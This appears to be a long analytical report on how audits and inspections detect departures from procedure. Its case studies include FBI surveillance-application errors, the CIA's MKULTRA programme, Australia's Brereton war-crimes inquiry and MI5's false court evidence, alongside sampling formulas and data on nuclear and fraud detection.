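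In December 2019 the inspector general reported on four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The review found 17 significant errors or omissions, according to Lucas of NPR. Many claims had no supporting document in the Woods file. The most instructive failure concerned Christopher Steele, an outside source whose reports the FBI had used. The procedures required Steele's handling agent to approve the application's description of his reliability, but nobody obtained that approval. The agent later said he would have refused it because the description overstated Steele's record. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) recounts these findings and adds that the Justice Department came to regard at least two of the four applications as lacking probable cause.

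The Woods procedures test only the accuracy of what an application contains, so a Woods file can expose an unsupported claim but is nearly useless for finding something the agent left out. In interviews with the FBI, Steele's main source had contradicted him on several critical points, but the FBI kept relying on his reports in the renewals. A file could have held a genuine document for every sentence the court read and still have omitted the contradiction.

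To find out whether the Page case was an exception, the inspector general then examined 29 other applications at eight field offices, all approved between late 2014 and late 2019. Horowitz (2020) reported the first results in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. The FBI could not find the original Woods file for four of the 29, and for three of those it did not know whether one had ever existed. The other 25 applications all had apparent errors or inadequately supported claims, with an average of about 20 each and about 65 in the worst.

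The final audit, in September 2021, reported that the Justice Department had notified the court of 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. The department considered four of these errors material, meaning that they could have influenced the court's decision. In another 209 instances, a supporting document existed but was not in the Woods file, where the procedures required it to be. A wider inventory of more than 7,000 applications found at least 183 with missing or incomplete Woods files, including the four applications identified earlier.

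Of the 209 errors, 162 were identified from problems that the inspector general's auditors had found in the Woods files. FBI field-office lawyers found the other 47 when they later reviewed the same applications using the case files and other FBI records. Even a careful review of files built for auditing had therefore missed more than a fifth of the 209 errors.

A commentary in Lawfare, a website on national security law, calls the errors mostly technical and points out that none affected the outcome of any application. Of the 205 errors the department called non-material, 42 were wrong dates and 38 were typing errors, which supports this view, but another 93 were claims that deviated from their source. One of these said the target had returned from a country of concern, when the source document said he had come from a different continent. The department that made the applications also judged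 which errors were material, and the inspector general made no such judgement of his own. Field staff were more lenient still. In 30 instances they told the auditors that something was not an error and the department's lawyers later decided that it was. The department counted one of these, which the field office had dismissed as "subjective", among the four material errors.

The argument about materiality has limited bearing on whether audits detect departures. Agents and supervisors had signed forms saying that the support was in the file, and in several hundred instances it was not. These are departures from an approved procedure even if the judge would have signed the warrant anyway. Because the signature was the only record of a supervisor's check, the auditors could not tell whether the supervisor had read the file closely and missed things or had not opened it.

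The file was also easy to change later. In March 2020 the FBI's general counsel told every field office to account for its Woods files and fix any that were missing or incomplete. Offices rebuilt files from other records, and the FBI then told the court that it had "accounted for" them all, without saying how many it had rebuilt. Files also changed less deliberately when some agents kept one file for a series of renewals and removed documents that the latest application no longer used. Anyone who later checked the first application against that file would find gaps that had not been there when the application was made.

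### When the office knows the reviewers are coming

The FBI and the Justice Department had been checking these applications for years before the inspector general's audit. Lawyers in each FBI field office reviewed at least one of its applications a year, and the department's National Security Division reviewed at least one from each of 25 to 30 offices. Horowitz's auditors collected 34 of the resulting reports, which covered 42 applications from the same eight offices. The reports listed about 390 issues, or roughly nine per application, compared with the 20 or so per application that the auditors had found.

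Horowitz gives a plausible reason for the difference. Field offices learned in advance which application the reviewers would examine, and the reviewers expected them to gather evidence for it, which could come from anywhere. An agent therefore had time to look for a document he had never put in the Woods file, and a claim that was unsupported when the application was made could have support by the time of the review. The inspector general's auditors, by contrast, accepted only what was in the Woods file.

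This suggests that advance notice reduces some kinds of findings more than others. If the inspector general's auditors had also accepted documents from anywhere, the 209 instances in which support turned up elsewhere would have disappeared. The 209 errors would have remained, or about seven per application, which is close to the nine or so in the announced reviews. On these figures, the announced reviews may have been reasonably good at finding claims that were wrong, but they could not show whether agents had done the checking when they were supposed to, before the court saw the application.

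The comparison is rough because only one application was in both groups, the reviewers may have counted issues differently, and the preliminary figure of 20 included some false alarms that later work removed. Notice also coincided with the looser standard of evidence, so their effects can't be separated. Still, the mechanism is simple enough that it probably had some effect. It also explains why a history of mild review results is weak evidence that staff follow a procedure if they had time to prepare for each review.

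The announced reviews had nevertheless found problems in 39 of the 42 applications. FBI headquarters received the field lawyers' reports but used them only to confirm that each office had done its review. Nobody there combined the results or asked what they implied about the Woods procedures. The National Security Division did write reports on trends, but the three most recent came out between 16 months and two years after the period they covered, and did not address why the errors kept occurring. Completed reviews in FBI offices already contained much of what the inspector general found in 2020.

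The National Security Division told the court in April 2020 that it would stop giving advance notice for reviews after 30 September of that year. The blog emptywheel (2020), which quotes the filing, proposes doing both things in order. Reviewers would first take a batch of Woods files without warning and see whether the documents were in them, and only then visit with notice, to learn whether any missing support existed elsewhere. This seems right to me as a matter of design—

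the first step tests whether agents followed the procedure, and the second tests whether what they told the court was true.

All 29 applications predate the reforms the FBI's director ordered in December 2019, and the rules on accuracy changed again in July 2021. The figures therefore describe how the Woods procedures worked in their first two decades and do not measure how well the FBI complies now.

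### MKULTRA

MKULTRA was the CIA's research into chemical, biological and radiological materials that could control human behaviour in secret operations. The agency's inspector general examined it in 1963 as part of a survey of the Technical Services Division, which ran the programme. The CIA's *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA* (1963) went to the director on 26 July in a single copy because of the programme's "unusual sensitivity".

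The inspector general credited the programme with major accomplishments but concluded that its structure, operational controls and administration of research projects needed improvement. He also found that some of the testing "under simulated operational conditions" carried excessive risk to the CIA. Some of the people tested did not know they were subjects. The division defended itself on that point in a written reply to the draft, but the reply addressed only three of the ten recommendations. According to the CIA's *MKULTRA* (1963), a memorandum of the conversation, the division's chief said that the other seven amounted to tightening the administration of the programme's charter, which he welcomed.

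An inspection can therefore find something serious even where staff have written little down, if the inspector can talk to the people who run the programme. But those people had a good deal of influence over what the inspector general wrote. He had agreed with Richard Helms, the deputy director whose directorate included the division, that one inspector would handle MKULTRA and that as few people as possible would know of it. Helms and the division's chief would discuss the draft before anyone decided which parts could go into the main report on the division. The finding survived, but very few people had access to it.

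Inspectors had come across the drug work before. When a Senate committee under Edward Kennedy took an interest in the programme, the inspector general's office went back to its earlier surveys of the division. The 1957 survey contained several references to MKULTRA's drug research, according to the CIA's *Kennedy Committee Interest in IG Surveys of OTS*. The references alone don't show that the 1957 inspectors saw anything wrong, and they may not have.

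It is less clear than the programme's reputation suggests whether any of this was unauthorised, because the agency's leadership had approved much of the programme. The CIA's *MKULTRA/MKDELTA* quotes the 1963 report as saying that the deputy director for plans had to personally approve any use of the programme's products in an operation. Tests on unwitting people under simulated operational conditions are hard to classify as either research, which the charter covered, or operational use, which needed that approval. According to the CIA, the inspector general also noted that Helms had told him in May 1963 of briefing the director on the testing, and that the director "indicated no disagreement".

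If the director knew about the tests and let them continue, most were not departures in this report's sense, however badly the subjects were treated. The 1963 findings are mostly criticisms of how the agency designed and controlled the programme. But the evidence for the director's consent is a note of what Helms said about a conversation, and Helms was not a neutral witness. Silence during a briefing is also a weak form of permission, because it doesn't show which tests the director had in mind. Some tests may well have gone beyond what he would have accepted, but without records of what staff planned and who approved it, neither an auditor nor a defender of the programme could establish whether they did.

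In 1973 the CIA destroyed files on MKULTRA, which the agency's *Destruction of Records on Drugs and Toxins* (1975) describes as an umbrella project for funding sensitive activities. Two years later the inspector general looked into the loss by talking to staff at the records centre, the archives and the science directorate and going through some of the surviving office files. He kept the inquiry narrow to avoid interfering with others, including one by the FBI.

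Financial records of the programme surfaced in 1977. The Senate Intelligence Committee held a hearing that year with the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, and printed documents about the discovery. If a programme exists largely to channel money, its accounts will cover most of what it does, even if the scientists keep no notes. Accountants make these records to track spending, so someone destroying evidence of experiments may overlook them. An investigator can get a date, a sum and perhaps a name from a payment record, but it will seldom show what a researcher did to a subject, let alone whether the subject had agreed.

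### Which records help most

The most useful records in these cases are those that several people made at the time, for some purpose other than proving compliance. The telephone companies' data on what they handed over met all of these conditions. The FBI unit that needed the cover arranged for the covering letters months later, so those letters met none of the conditions.

The purpose of a record is probably the easiest of these to overlook. Staff know when a file is kept for auditors, and they can complete it before a visit and sign it without effort. Few people think about a future audit when they approve an invoice or answer a colleague's e-mail. Files kept for auditors still seem a natural place to start, and the Woods files were worth reading because a missing document was itself a finding.

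Even the telephone companies' data cannot show whether an official with authority had approved a request beforehand. To establish that, the auditor still needs the organisation's own approval records and a way to date them. It makes sense to secure the outside records and copies of the internal files before announcing the review, since staff could otherwise fill gaps in the files before the auditor sees them.

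## What interviews add and when they fail

A manager who approves something by word of mouth leaves no record to secure, so the auditor has to ask people about it. In Australia, interviews exposed killings that the army had recorded as lawful. Interviews can also show an auditor where else to look, as when the CIA debriefer with the power drill told Helgerson's team about an earlier mock execution. But a witness can refuse, forget or lie. At MI5, Britain's domestic security service, investigators interviewed staff for many hours and still got a false account.

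### How audit interviews work

In most audit interviews, no law forces anyone to answer. An employer can usually order its staff to cooperate and discipline those who refuse, but it cannot compel people who have left or who never worked there. Some official inquiries can legally summon such people and penalise them for refusing to answer.

Auditors generally do best to start with the people who have the least at stake. In the toxin laboratory, they might begin with whoever maintains the badge reader, then interview the night-shift technicians one at a time in quick succession, and leave the supervisor until last. If they began with the supervisor, he would learn what they suspected and could speak to the technicians before the auditors did. Asking people to describe what happened in their own words before showing them the records also helps. A technician who has already seen the badge data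 may fit her memory to it. If she hasn't seen it, she may give a date or a name that the auditors can check, and they can ask her about any discrepancy afterwards.

An auditor can promise to leave a witness's name out of the report, though in a small unit colleagues may guess it. The law can also override the promise. In the MI5 case, the High Court ordered the agency to disclose notes of interviews with its officers, according to the BBC's *How MI5 piled falsehood on falsehood in the case of neo-Nazi spy*.

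Witnesses who may have committed a crime have a stronger reason for silence. In common-law countries, people can normally refuse to answer a question if the answer might help convict them. A law that removes this right usually offers use immunity in exchange, which bars the use of a compelled answer against the person who gave it. Prosecutors can still use the answer against other people and charge the witness with lying. Suppose a technician admits under compulsion that he stole a vial and explains where he hid it. Under the narrower form of immunity, prosecutors cannot use his admission but can use the vial. The wider form also protects him against evidence that investigators found through his answer. Under either form, prosecutors can still convict him on evidence they obtained independently.

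Immunity brings out facts but can also ruin a prosecution, because the defence will argue that the case against the witness grew out of his compelled testimony. Oliver North was a White House aide in the Iran–Contra affair, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted money to Nicaraguan rebels. He testified to Congress in 1987 under a grant of immunity. A jury convicted him in 1989, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because the trial judge had not ruled out that witnesses had drawn on North's testimony. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Prosecutors can reduce this risk by sealing their own evidence before the witness testifies and by keeping the compelled answers away from anyone working on the criminal case. An auditor who only needs to establish what happened loses little by offering immunity, but the offer may make it harder for the organisation to have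 the witness prosecuted later.

### The Afghanistan inquiry

Rumours about Australian special forces in Afghanistan circulated for years before the military investigated them seriously. The investigation grew out of a 2016 report by Samantha Crompvoets, a sociologist commissioned by the army, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Brereton IGADF redacted report released* (2020). While she was studying the culture of the special forces, people who served in or alongside them told her in conversation about unlawful killings. She had no power to make anyone talk. This may have helped, because she was not trying to establish anyone's guilt and was outside the soldiers' chain of command.

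The allegations went to the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF), who ran an inquiry independently of the military chain of command and the government. It covered events from 2005 to 2016. Paul Brereton, a judge and a major general in the army reserve, led the team, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Afghanistan Inquiry FAQ*. The team interviewed 423 witnesses and reviewed more than 20,000 documents and 25,000 images, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Inspector General of the Australian Defence Force*. Helgerson's team at the CIA conducted about a quarter as many interviews. The chief of the defence force received the report on 6 November 2020, four years after the inquiry began and 15 years after the earliest events it covered.

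Brereton found credible information that 25 Australian personnel were involved in unlawfully killing 39 people. Jenkins (2020) reported in *Special forces soldiers murdered 39 civilians, Afghanistan war crimes report alleges* that the dead included prisoners, farmers and other civilians. "Credible information" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal court, and the public version of the report leaves out details that could identify the soldiers or prejudice a trial.

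Earlier inquiries had looked at some of these deaths and found nothing wrong. They relied heavily on the special forces' own operational reports and tended to dismiss complaints from Afghan villagers as insurgent propaganda or attempts to get compensation. According to the Brereton report, soldiers carried spare weapons and radios to place beside bodies so photographs would show an armed enemy. Patrols then described the deaths in standard wording that made them look lawful.

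Several people had made these records at the time, and an auditor who compared the reports with the photographs would have found that they matched. The match confirmed very little, because the people who made the records belonged to the group whose conduct was in question. Someone who had been there had to explain that the patrol had brought the weapon with it.

Brereton could compel witnesses to answer even when the answer incriminated them, and gave them use immunity in return. Compulsion also lets a soldier who testifies tell his friends that he had no choice. It is hard to say how much the power contributed. The first disclosures, to Crompvoets, were voluntary, but it seems unlikely that many soldiers would have described killings they had taken part in without some protection from prosecution.

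Critics complained about how the inquiry treated its witnesses. After IGADF received a complaint in August 2025, Alan Blow, a former chief justice of Tasmania, and Michael Griffin, a former law enforcement integrity commissioner, reviewed it and others made in the press, in podcasts and to a royal commission on veterans' suicide. They examined the inquiry's records, including interview recordings and transcripts. All 20 of their findings rejected the allegations, and IGADF reports that they found no evidence of bullying, improper coercion, unfairness or bias.

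The recordings make this reply stronger than a denial by the interviewers would have been, but they are less informative about what happened outside the interview room or about the strain on a soldier who has to testify about his friends. IGADF was also reviewing criticism of its own inquiry, and it has published only a summary of the review because the full text contains inquiry evidence. Outsiders therefore can't check how the reviewers came to reject all 20.

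The other main criticism, made by many soldiers and veterans, was that Brereton let officers off too lightly. He put most of the blame on soldiers and patrol commanders, who were typically corporals and sergeants, and found no evidence that more senior officers knew of the killings. IGADF later appointed a retired senior army officer and a former managing partner of a law firm to examine the culture in which those officers had exercised command. They did not find that anyone from troop commanders to defence headquarters knew of or reasonably suspected war crimes.

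False reports would explain that ignorance, since an officer who read them would have seen only lawful deaths. But they would also have given an excuse to an officer who suspected the truth and preferred not to ask, and he would have every reason to tell an inquiry that he suspected nothing. The finding is therefore hard to test. If it is right, the army's normal reporting failed for years to alert anyone who commanded the patrols to the killings, which is an even worse failure of detection than if officers had known and covered them up.

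After the report, the government set up a separate office to investigate the alleged crimes with the federal police, partly because criminal investigators had to keep their work free of the compelled answers. In March 2023, more than two years after the inquiry reported, police charged a former special forces soldier with murder as a war crime. A civil court reached findings sooner in another case. Ben Roberts-Smith, a highly decorated former soldier who denies wrongdoing, sued newspapers that had accused him of murdering prisoners. In June 2023 a Federal Court judge found several of the killings proved on the balance of probabilities, which does not establish criminal guilt, and appeal judges upheld the decision in 2025. Afghan villagers and soldiers who had served with him testified, so witnesses were willing to describe some killings in court, without the privacy of the inquiry.

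### MI5 and agent X

In June 2020 Daniel De Simone, a BBC journalist, was investigating a violent right-wing extremist, known in court as X, who was also an MI5 informant. MI5's policy is to neither confirm nor deny that anyone is an informant. Its head of communications, known as Officer 2, departed from this policy by telling De Simone in telephone calls that X was one, in order to persuade him to leave X out of a broadcast. In 2022 the attorney general asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying X. Witness A, an MI5 deputy director, stated in evidence that the agency had kept to its policy throughout its talks with De Simone.

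Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain (2025), in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC*, recount that Witness A had not been on the calls and relied on Officer 2's memory of them. Special advocates, the security-cleared lawyers who represented the BBC's interests in the secret hearings, asked for notes of the calls. MI5 replied that there were none, and argued that if anyone had departed from the policy, someone would have recorded it. The judges pointed out that the lack of notes should have made MI5 less confident of its account. MI5 also told the special advocates that it had no policy of making notes of all such calls, but a written policy required staff to write up every contact with the media. Officer 2 later said he had "almost certainly" made notes but no longer had them.

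The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the intelligence agencies' use of surveillance and informants, had also come close to establishing that Officer 2 departed from the policy. In August 2022 its inspectors found a document in MI5's files that authorised him to do so if he thought it necessary. In a draft report of February 2023, they concluded that he had. MI5 denied it, and IPCO accepted the denial in its final report of March 2024. The document showed only that Officer 2 had permission, so the inspectors relied on MI5's account of what he had said on the telephone.

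De Simone had recorded some of the calls. When he told MI5 in November 2024 that the BBC planned to report the false evidence, government lawyers replied that the agency stood by Witness A's entire account. In December MI5's lawyers went to the BBC and listened to a recording. MI5 then opened an internal disciplinary investigation and, with the home secretary, commissioned an external review by Sir Jonathan Jones, a former head of the government's legal service.

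Both concluded in April 2025 that nobody had deliberately misled the court. The internal investigators found that Officer 2 and a colleague, Officer 3, had failed to take reasonable care. Jones traced the false evidence to Officer 2's poor memory of calls that nobody had written up. He also argued that Officer 2 had no motive to lie about confirming X's status, because he had permission to do so, and that anyone at MI5 would have realised De Simone might have notes or recordings.

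Neither investigation had asked De Simone what Officer 2 had told him. He then gave the court evidence of nine calls, some 40 minutes or longer. Texts from October 2021, three months before Witness A signed his statement, suggested to De Simone that Officer 2 still remembered the calls clearly. Officer 2 had departed from the policy in every substantial conversation, and had also discussed the status of five other people De Simone was investigating. This weakens Jones's argument about motive, because permission to talk about X would not have covered the other five.

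On 2 July 2025 Carr and colleagues ruled that they could not rely on either investigation. They considered De Simone the obvious starting point, since MI5 had no record of the calls and Officer 2 said he did not recall them. They also found Jones's terms of reference incoherent. He had to establish what had happened without making findings about why individuals acted as they did, yet he found that nobody had meant to deceive. He first reached that view without speaking to Officer 2.

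After De Simone's new evidence arrived, the internal investigators interviewed Officer 2 again and kept to their conclusion that he had been honest. The judges accepted that the investigators had acted in good faith, but thought that people who had already reached firm conclusions would find it hard to reconsider them fairly. Jones, the external reviewer, also issued a supplement, in which he relied on the internal investigators' view of the most important question, whether Officer 2 had been honest.

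The prime minister ordered a new investigation in September 2025, led by Sir John Goldring, IPCO's deputy commissioner. His team interviewed 36 people over five weeks, including current and former intelligence staff, government lawyers and people at the BBC, according to IPCO's *Agent X Progress update to The Rt. Hon. Lord Hermer KC* (2025). It also obtained many documents that the courts had not received. The commissioner was satisfied with the cooperation, but found it "surprising" that relevant material was still turning up more than three years after his inspectors first looked at the case.

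In a report published in July 2026, Goldring rejected poor memory as the explanation. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), Officer 2 had known throughout what he had done and had failed to report it, and others at MI5 also knew. Goldring also found that nobody had obtained proper authorisation for the departure. This contradicts a premise that both Jones and the High Court had accepted, and means the calls themselves were an unauthorised departure. The lack of authorisation may also have given Officer 2 a reason to conceal them.

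According to IBTimes UK's *Why Is MI5 Being Accused of Lying to the Courts?*, Goldring concluded that Officer 2 had "repeatedly told lies" and that Officer 3 had misled colleagues and not acted in good faith. Goldring also criticised Witness A for overstating what he knew. MI5 accepted the findings without reservation and told the High Court that one officer had resigned and that it had suspended another, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's domestic spy agency admits giving courts evidence based on ‘lies’*.

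The three investigations differed in too many ways to isolate one reason for Goldring's success. He had the BBC's evidence from the start, more documents, a wider choice of witnesses and no earlier conclusion to defend. But the investigators in the first two could easily have asked De Simone. The BBC's barrister had told the court on 2 May 2025 that he expected MI5 to want to contact De Simone.

### What makes people talk

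Legal compulsion is most useful with a witness who would tell the truth but does not want to be seen volunteering it, and does less to stop someone who is prepared to lie. Anyone who knowingly gives false information for a witness statement in an English court can face contempt proceedings. Officer 3 had acknowledged in an email that misleading the court in this way could amount to perjury, IBTimes UK reports, but the false account went ahead anyway. On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its officers would not be in the public interest, though it left open the possibility that police might pass evidence to prosecutors, according to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026). If officers expect courts to respond this way, the threat of punishment for lying will deter them less.

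The MI5 team that handled X tried to correct the account by pointing out that the agency had departed from its policy, but Goldring found that Officer 3 had "effectively shut down" their attempt. Their knowledge was of little use while it had to pass through someone with an interest in suppressing it. Goldring later had a message sent to all current MI5 staff, inviting anyone with relevant information to contact his team directly. Such an invitation lets staff bypass an obstructive manager, but a junior officer still has to believe that nobody will punish him for accepting it. Immunity from prosecution does not remove that fear, because colleagues can still shun a witness and a manager can still block his next posting.

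People outside a unit, or new to it, have less to lose by speaking up. The CIA officers who reported what had happened to al-Nashiri were newly arrived and on temporary duty, and De Simone did not work for MI5. But such witnesses may also know less about what the unit did, and few outsiders will have taken part in the events themselves, as De Simone did by telephone. Where no outsider took part, an auditor may have to rely on people who have since left the unit, such as the former soldiers in Australia.

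It also matters how close the interviewer is to the witnesses. A lawyer for X's former partner, whom he had abused, pointed out that MI5's internal investigators seemed very close to the witnesses. One investigator had thanked them for their "time and honesty". Courtesy helps an interview, but an investigator who thanks witnesses for their honesty has already started to assume that they told the truth, which is what he is supposed to be investigating.

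A witness is usually safer, and more useful, when others can confirm the account. With 423 witnesses, Brereton could compare what soldiers from the same patrol said, and no soldier had to be the only accuser. However, agreement means little if everyone has the same source. Officer 3, Witness A and MI5's lawyers all repeated Officer 2's claim that the agency had kept to its policy. Carr and colleagues said that when a witness gives evidence on behalf of an organisation, the statement should name the people who supplied each fact. An auditor can do the same in interviews by asking each witness how they know. At MI5, the answers would have led back to one man's account of his telephone calls, which the auditor could have checked with the journalist.

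## How likely an audit is to find a departure

MI5's first investigators interviewed the right officers but never approached the journalist who had recorded the calls. An audit can fail because the auditors look in the wrong place, even when the records are good and the witnesses truthful. Auditors who sample records at random can calculate how likely they are to miss a departure that left a record. It is much harder to find out how often real audits succeed, because nobody has a full list of the departures they missed.

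### The chance that a sample finds anything

Suppose auditors draw n records at random from a large set. A record might be a log entry, a case file or the transcript of an AI model's run, as in Anthropic's review of its evaluation runs. A share p of the records contain a departure, and a reviewer who reads one of these recognises the departure with probability s. Each record drawn therefore produces a finding with probability ps and no finding with probability 1 − ps. If the draws are independent, all n records produce nothing with probability (1 − ps)^n, so the chance of at least one finding is:

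1 − (1 − ps)^n

Suppose the ministry in charge of the toxin laboratory runs many such laboratories, which together log 100,000 store openings a year. In 200 of these (0.2%), a technician was alone. Auditors read 200 records and recognise 70% of the openings by a lone technician that they come across. With p = 0.002, s = 0.7 and n = 200, the chance of finding at least one is about 24%, so about three in four audits would find nothing. Reading 500 records raises the chance to about 50%, and reading 1,000 raises it to about 75%. To reach 95%, the auditors would need to read about 2,140.

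Much smaller samples are enough when a departure is common. The Justice Department's inspector general found possible violations in 22% of the FBI case files he examined. At that rate, a random sample of 12 files would have about a 95% chance of including at least one with a possible violation. Inspectors general have exposed many widespread practices with modest samples, but that is little evidence of how well they would detect rare ones.

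An audit that is likely to find at least one departure can still have a very low detection rate, meaning the share of departures it finds. The ministry's auditors, reading 2,140 records, would on average find only three of the 200 solitary openings, a detection rate of 1.5%. This may not matter if the openings all follow from one supervisor's instruction, because a single finding can lead the auditors to the rest, but if they are unrelated acts by different people, the auditors will miss nearly all of them. A departure that happened only once in the 100,000 openings likewise has a 1.5% chance of being read and recognised.

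The formula assumes that departures are scattered, but in practice they tend to cluster around particular people and places. Suppose 500 technicians each made 200 of the openings, and one technician made all the solitary ones. Auditors who draw 200 records from the whole set still have a 24% chance of finding at least one. If they instead pick one technician at random and read all 200 of that person's records, the chance falls to about 0.2%, because they have to pick the one technician who made the solitary openings.

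Auditors who have some idea where departures are likely can do much better than if they picked records at random. If a tip lets them narrow the search to a set of records in which 2% contain a departure, checking about 213 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. However, the audit then reveals little about the records they set aside.

### Recognising a departure

Reading more records does not help if the reviewer cannot recognise a departure. The CIA lawyer who reviewed the waterboarding tapes looked at the whole collection, so sampling error cannot explain why he reported no deviation. He had effectively no chance of recognising the departure that Helgerson's team later identified.

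An average value of s can hide differences between reviewers. If s is 0.7 because every reviewer notices seven departures in ten, a reviewer who reads enough records will eventually find one. But s could also be 0.7 because seven reviewers in ten know the rule and the other three don't. An audit by one randomly assigned reviewer then has at most a 70% chance of finding a departure, however many records that reviewer reads. Adding a second reviewer would help more than doubling the sample would.

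Reviewers also flag some compliant records by mistake. If they flag 1% of them, the ministry's 2,140 records will produce about 21 false alarms and three real findings. Someone has to investigate all 24, and a team that has just cleared ten in a row may examine the eleventh less carefully. Flagging records on weaker grounds raises s but usually adds false alarms.

### What a clean sample leaves open

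Suppose auditors read 200 records and find no departures. The rule of three approximates the highest departure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result. If a share q of records contain a departure that the reviewer would recognise, the chance of finding none in a sample of n records is (1 − q)^n. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 200 records, this rate is about 1.5%.

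For 200 records, the limit is 1.5%. It applies only to departures that the reviewer would recognise, so with s = 0.7 the limit for all departures is about 2.1%. That is about 2,100 solitary openings among the ministry's 100,000, more than ten times the number in the example. The audit office could truthfully report that it had examined 200 records and found no departures, but many readers would take this as much stronger evidence of compliance than it is.

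The rule depends on random selection. It does not apply if managers choose the records, or if staff know which files the reviewers will ask for and have time to repair them.

The limit also applies only to the set of records from which the auditors drew the sample. They cannot calculate a limit for the laboratory's day shift, which was outside the scope, or for conduct that left no record. A clean sample of night-shift records is equally likely whether the day shift broke the rule twice or every day. The auditors can only report what the scope left out and why.

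### Estimating what two reviews missed

Two independent reviews of the same records can give an estimate of how many departures both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one team finds 12 departures and another, working separately, finds 10, of which six are also on the first team's list. The second team has found six of the first team's 12, which suggests that it detects about half of all departures. If its 10 findings are half, there are about 20 in total. In general, where the teams find n1 and n2 departures and have m in common:

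N ≈ n1·n2 / m

Between them the teams found 16 different departures (12 + 10 − 6), so about four were found by neither. With numbers this small, that estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. It would be seven if the overlap had been five, and about two if the overlap had been seven.

The larger worry is that the teams' successes may not be independent. Some departures are easier to find than others, and two competent teams will tend to find the same easy ones. Suppose staff had concealed another 30 departures so well that neither team could find them. The teams would report the same 12, 10 and six, and the formula would still give 20 when the true number was 50. For deliberate concealment, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

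The overlap also grows if one team has seen the other's results or relied on its judgement, as Sir Jonathan Jones did with MI5's internal investigators. Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If the teams divide the files between them to save time, they will have few findings in common, and the formula will then give a large number of undetected departures.

Few organisations set up their reviews in a way that allows this method. The FBI lawyers who reread the surveillance applications found errors that the inspector general's auditors had missed, but the overlap between the two reviews is unknown because nobody recorded how many of the errors found by the auditors the lawyers would have found on their own.

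### Inspections of nuclear plants

Repeated inspections by different people allow a more elaborate version of the same reasoning. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), the economist Jonathan Feinstein used data from more than a thousand inspections by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An inspector's count of violations depends on how many the plant committed and how many the inspector noticed, so Feinstein modelled the two together. He examined how detection rates varied among inspectors and whether undetected violations were related to "abnormal occurrences", the NRC's term for significant safety events. The approach takes its name from his *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990).

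Suppose, for example, that two inspectors visit the same ten plants, and the first reports 60 violations while the second reports 30. If the plants behaved the same way throughout, the second inspector probably detects about half as much as the first. But if the second always came after the plants had fixed what the first found, she would report fewer violations even if she were just as good at detecting them. Feinstein's models allow for this by letting violations persist, or not, from one inspection to the next.

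Comparisons of this kind are better for ranking inspectors than for estimating how much the best of them misses. The counts of 60 and 30 would be the same whether the first inspector missed nothing and the second missed half of all violations, or the first missed half and the second missed three-quarters. To estimate absolute rates, the analyst has to add an assumption, for example that the best inspectors miss nothing or that violations follow a particular statistical pattern. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and its Detection*, applied the idea to US tax returns, with one equation for the extent of evasion and another for the fraction that examiners detected.

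Differences between inspectors can reflect judgement as well as skill. GAO has described several points at which NRC staff must use professional judgement, including when deciding whether a concern is a violation and how severe it is. A plant may therefore have few recorded violations because it is safe, because its inspector was poor, or because a good inspector had a high threshold for recording them.

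The NRC sends outside inspectors to US nuclear plants, and US rules also require the plants to have their own quality assurance programmes. The evidence suggests that the plants' internal auditors find very few problems, though it comes from a critic of the industry. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted more than 200 reported problems in a year at a group of plants it monitored. The plants' internal auditors had identified none of them. By the rule of three, a result of none in 200 would be unlikely if auditors identified more than about 1.5% of such problems.

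The auditors might have found some of the other 98.5% if nobody had reported them first. Operators and engineers work with the equipment every day and may report a fault long before an audit is due. Some of the problems may also have been outside the scope of the audits. But if auditors regularly found things that the operating staff had overlooked, they would probably have found at least a few of the 200.

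Limited scope is also a large part of why the regulator misses problems. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC once asked its senior managers what share of a plant's activities inspectors witness or otherwise evaluate in a year, and they answered 5%. If inspectors chose that 5% at random each year, a problem that lasted ten years would have about a 40% chance of falling within their sample at least once. They actually concentrate on important equipment such as emergency generators, so the chance is higher for that equipment and lower for the rest. The Union of Concerned Scientists also reviewed one year's near-misses and found that many involved problems that had existed for years, sometimes decades, despite the plants' own tests and inspections.

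The nuclear evidence is useful because it concerns breaches of safety rules, which resemble the departures in this report more closely than theft does. But a nuclear plant has a public regulator, detailed technical requirements, and equipment that can be physically inspected. Auditors of a secret programme may have none of these, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

### How companies discover fraud

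The largest body of data on detection inside organisations concerns fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, collected by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body. Tips first exposed 43% of them, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. The typical fraud had run for 12 months before anyone detected it.

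Most of the victims had internal auditors, at least in the regions where this is easy to check, so a lack of auditors explains little of internal audit's low share of detections there. In Asia-Pacific, 83% of the victims had an internal audit department, and internal audit first detected 13% of the frauds. In Latin America and the Caribbean the figures were 87% and 15%, and in Eastern Europe and Western and Central Asia they were 90% and 22%.

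These percentages are shares of detected frauds, not detection rates, and would be the same however many frauds went unnoticed. The sample is also selective, because ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had recently investigated and accepted it only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. This excludes suspected frauds with no identifiable culprit, which may well be the hardest for auditors to find.

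The 15% figure also understates what internal auditors contribute, because ACFE records only how a fraud was first detected. If a clerk reports a suspicious invoice and the auditors then uncover a two-year scheme, the case counts as a tip. Organisations alerted internal audit in 45% of cases after a fraud was discovered. So internal auditors probably do more to establish the extent of a fraud than to detect it initially.

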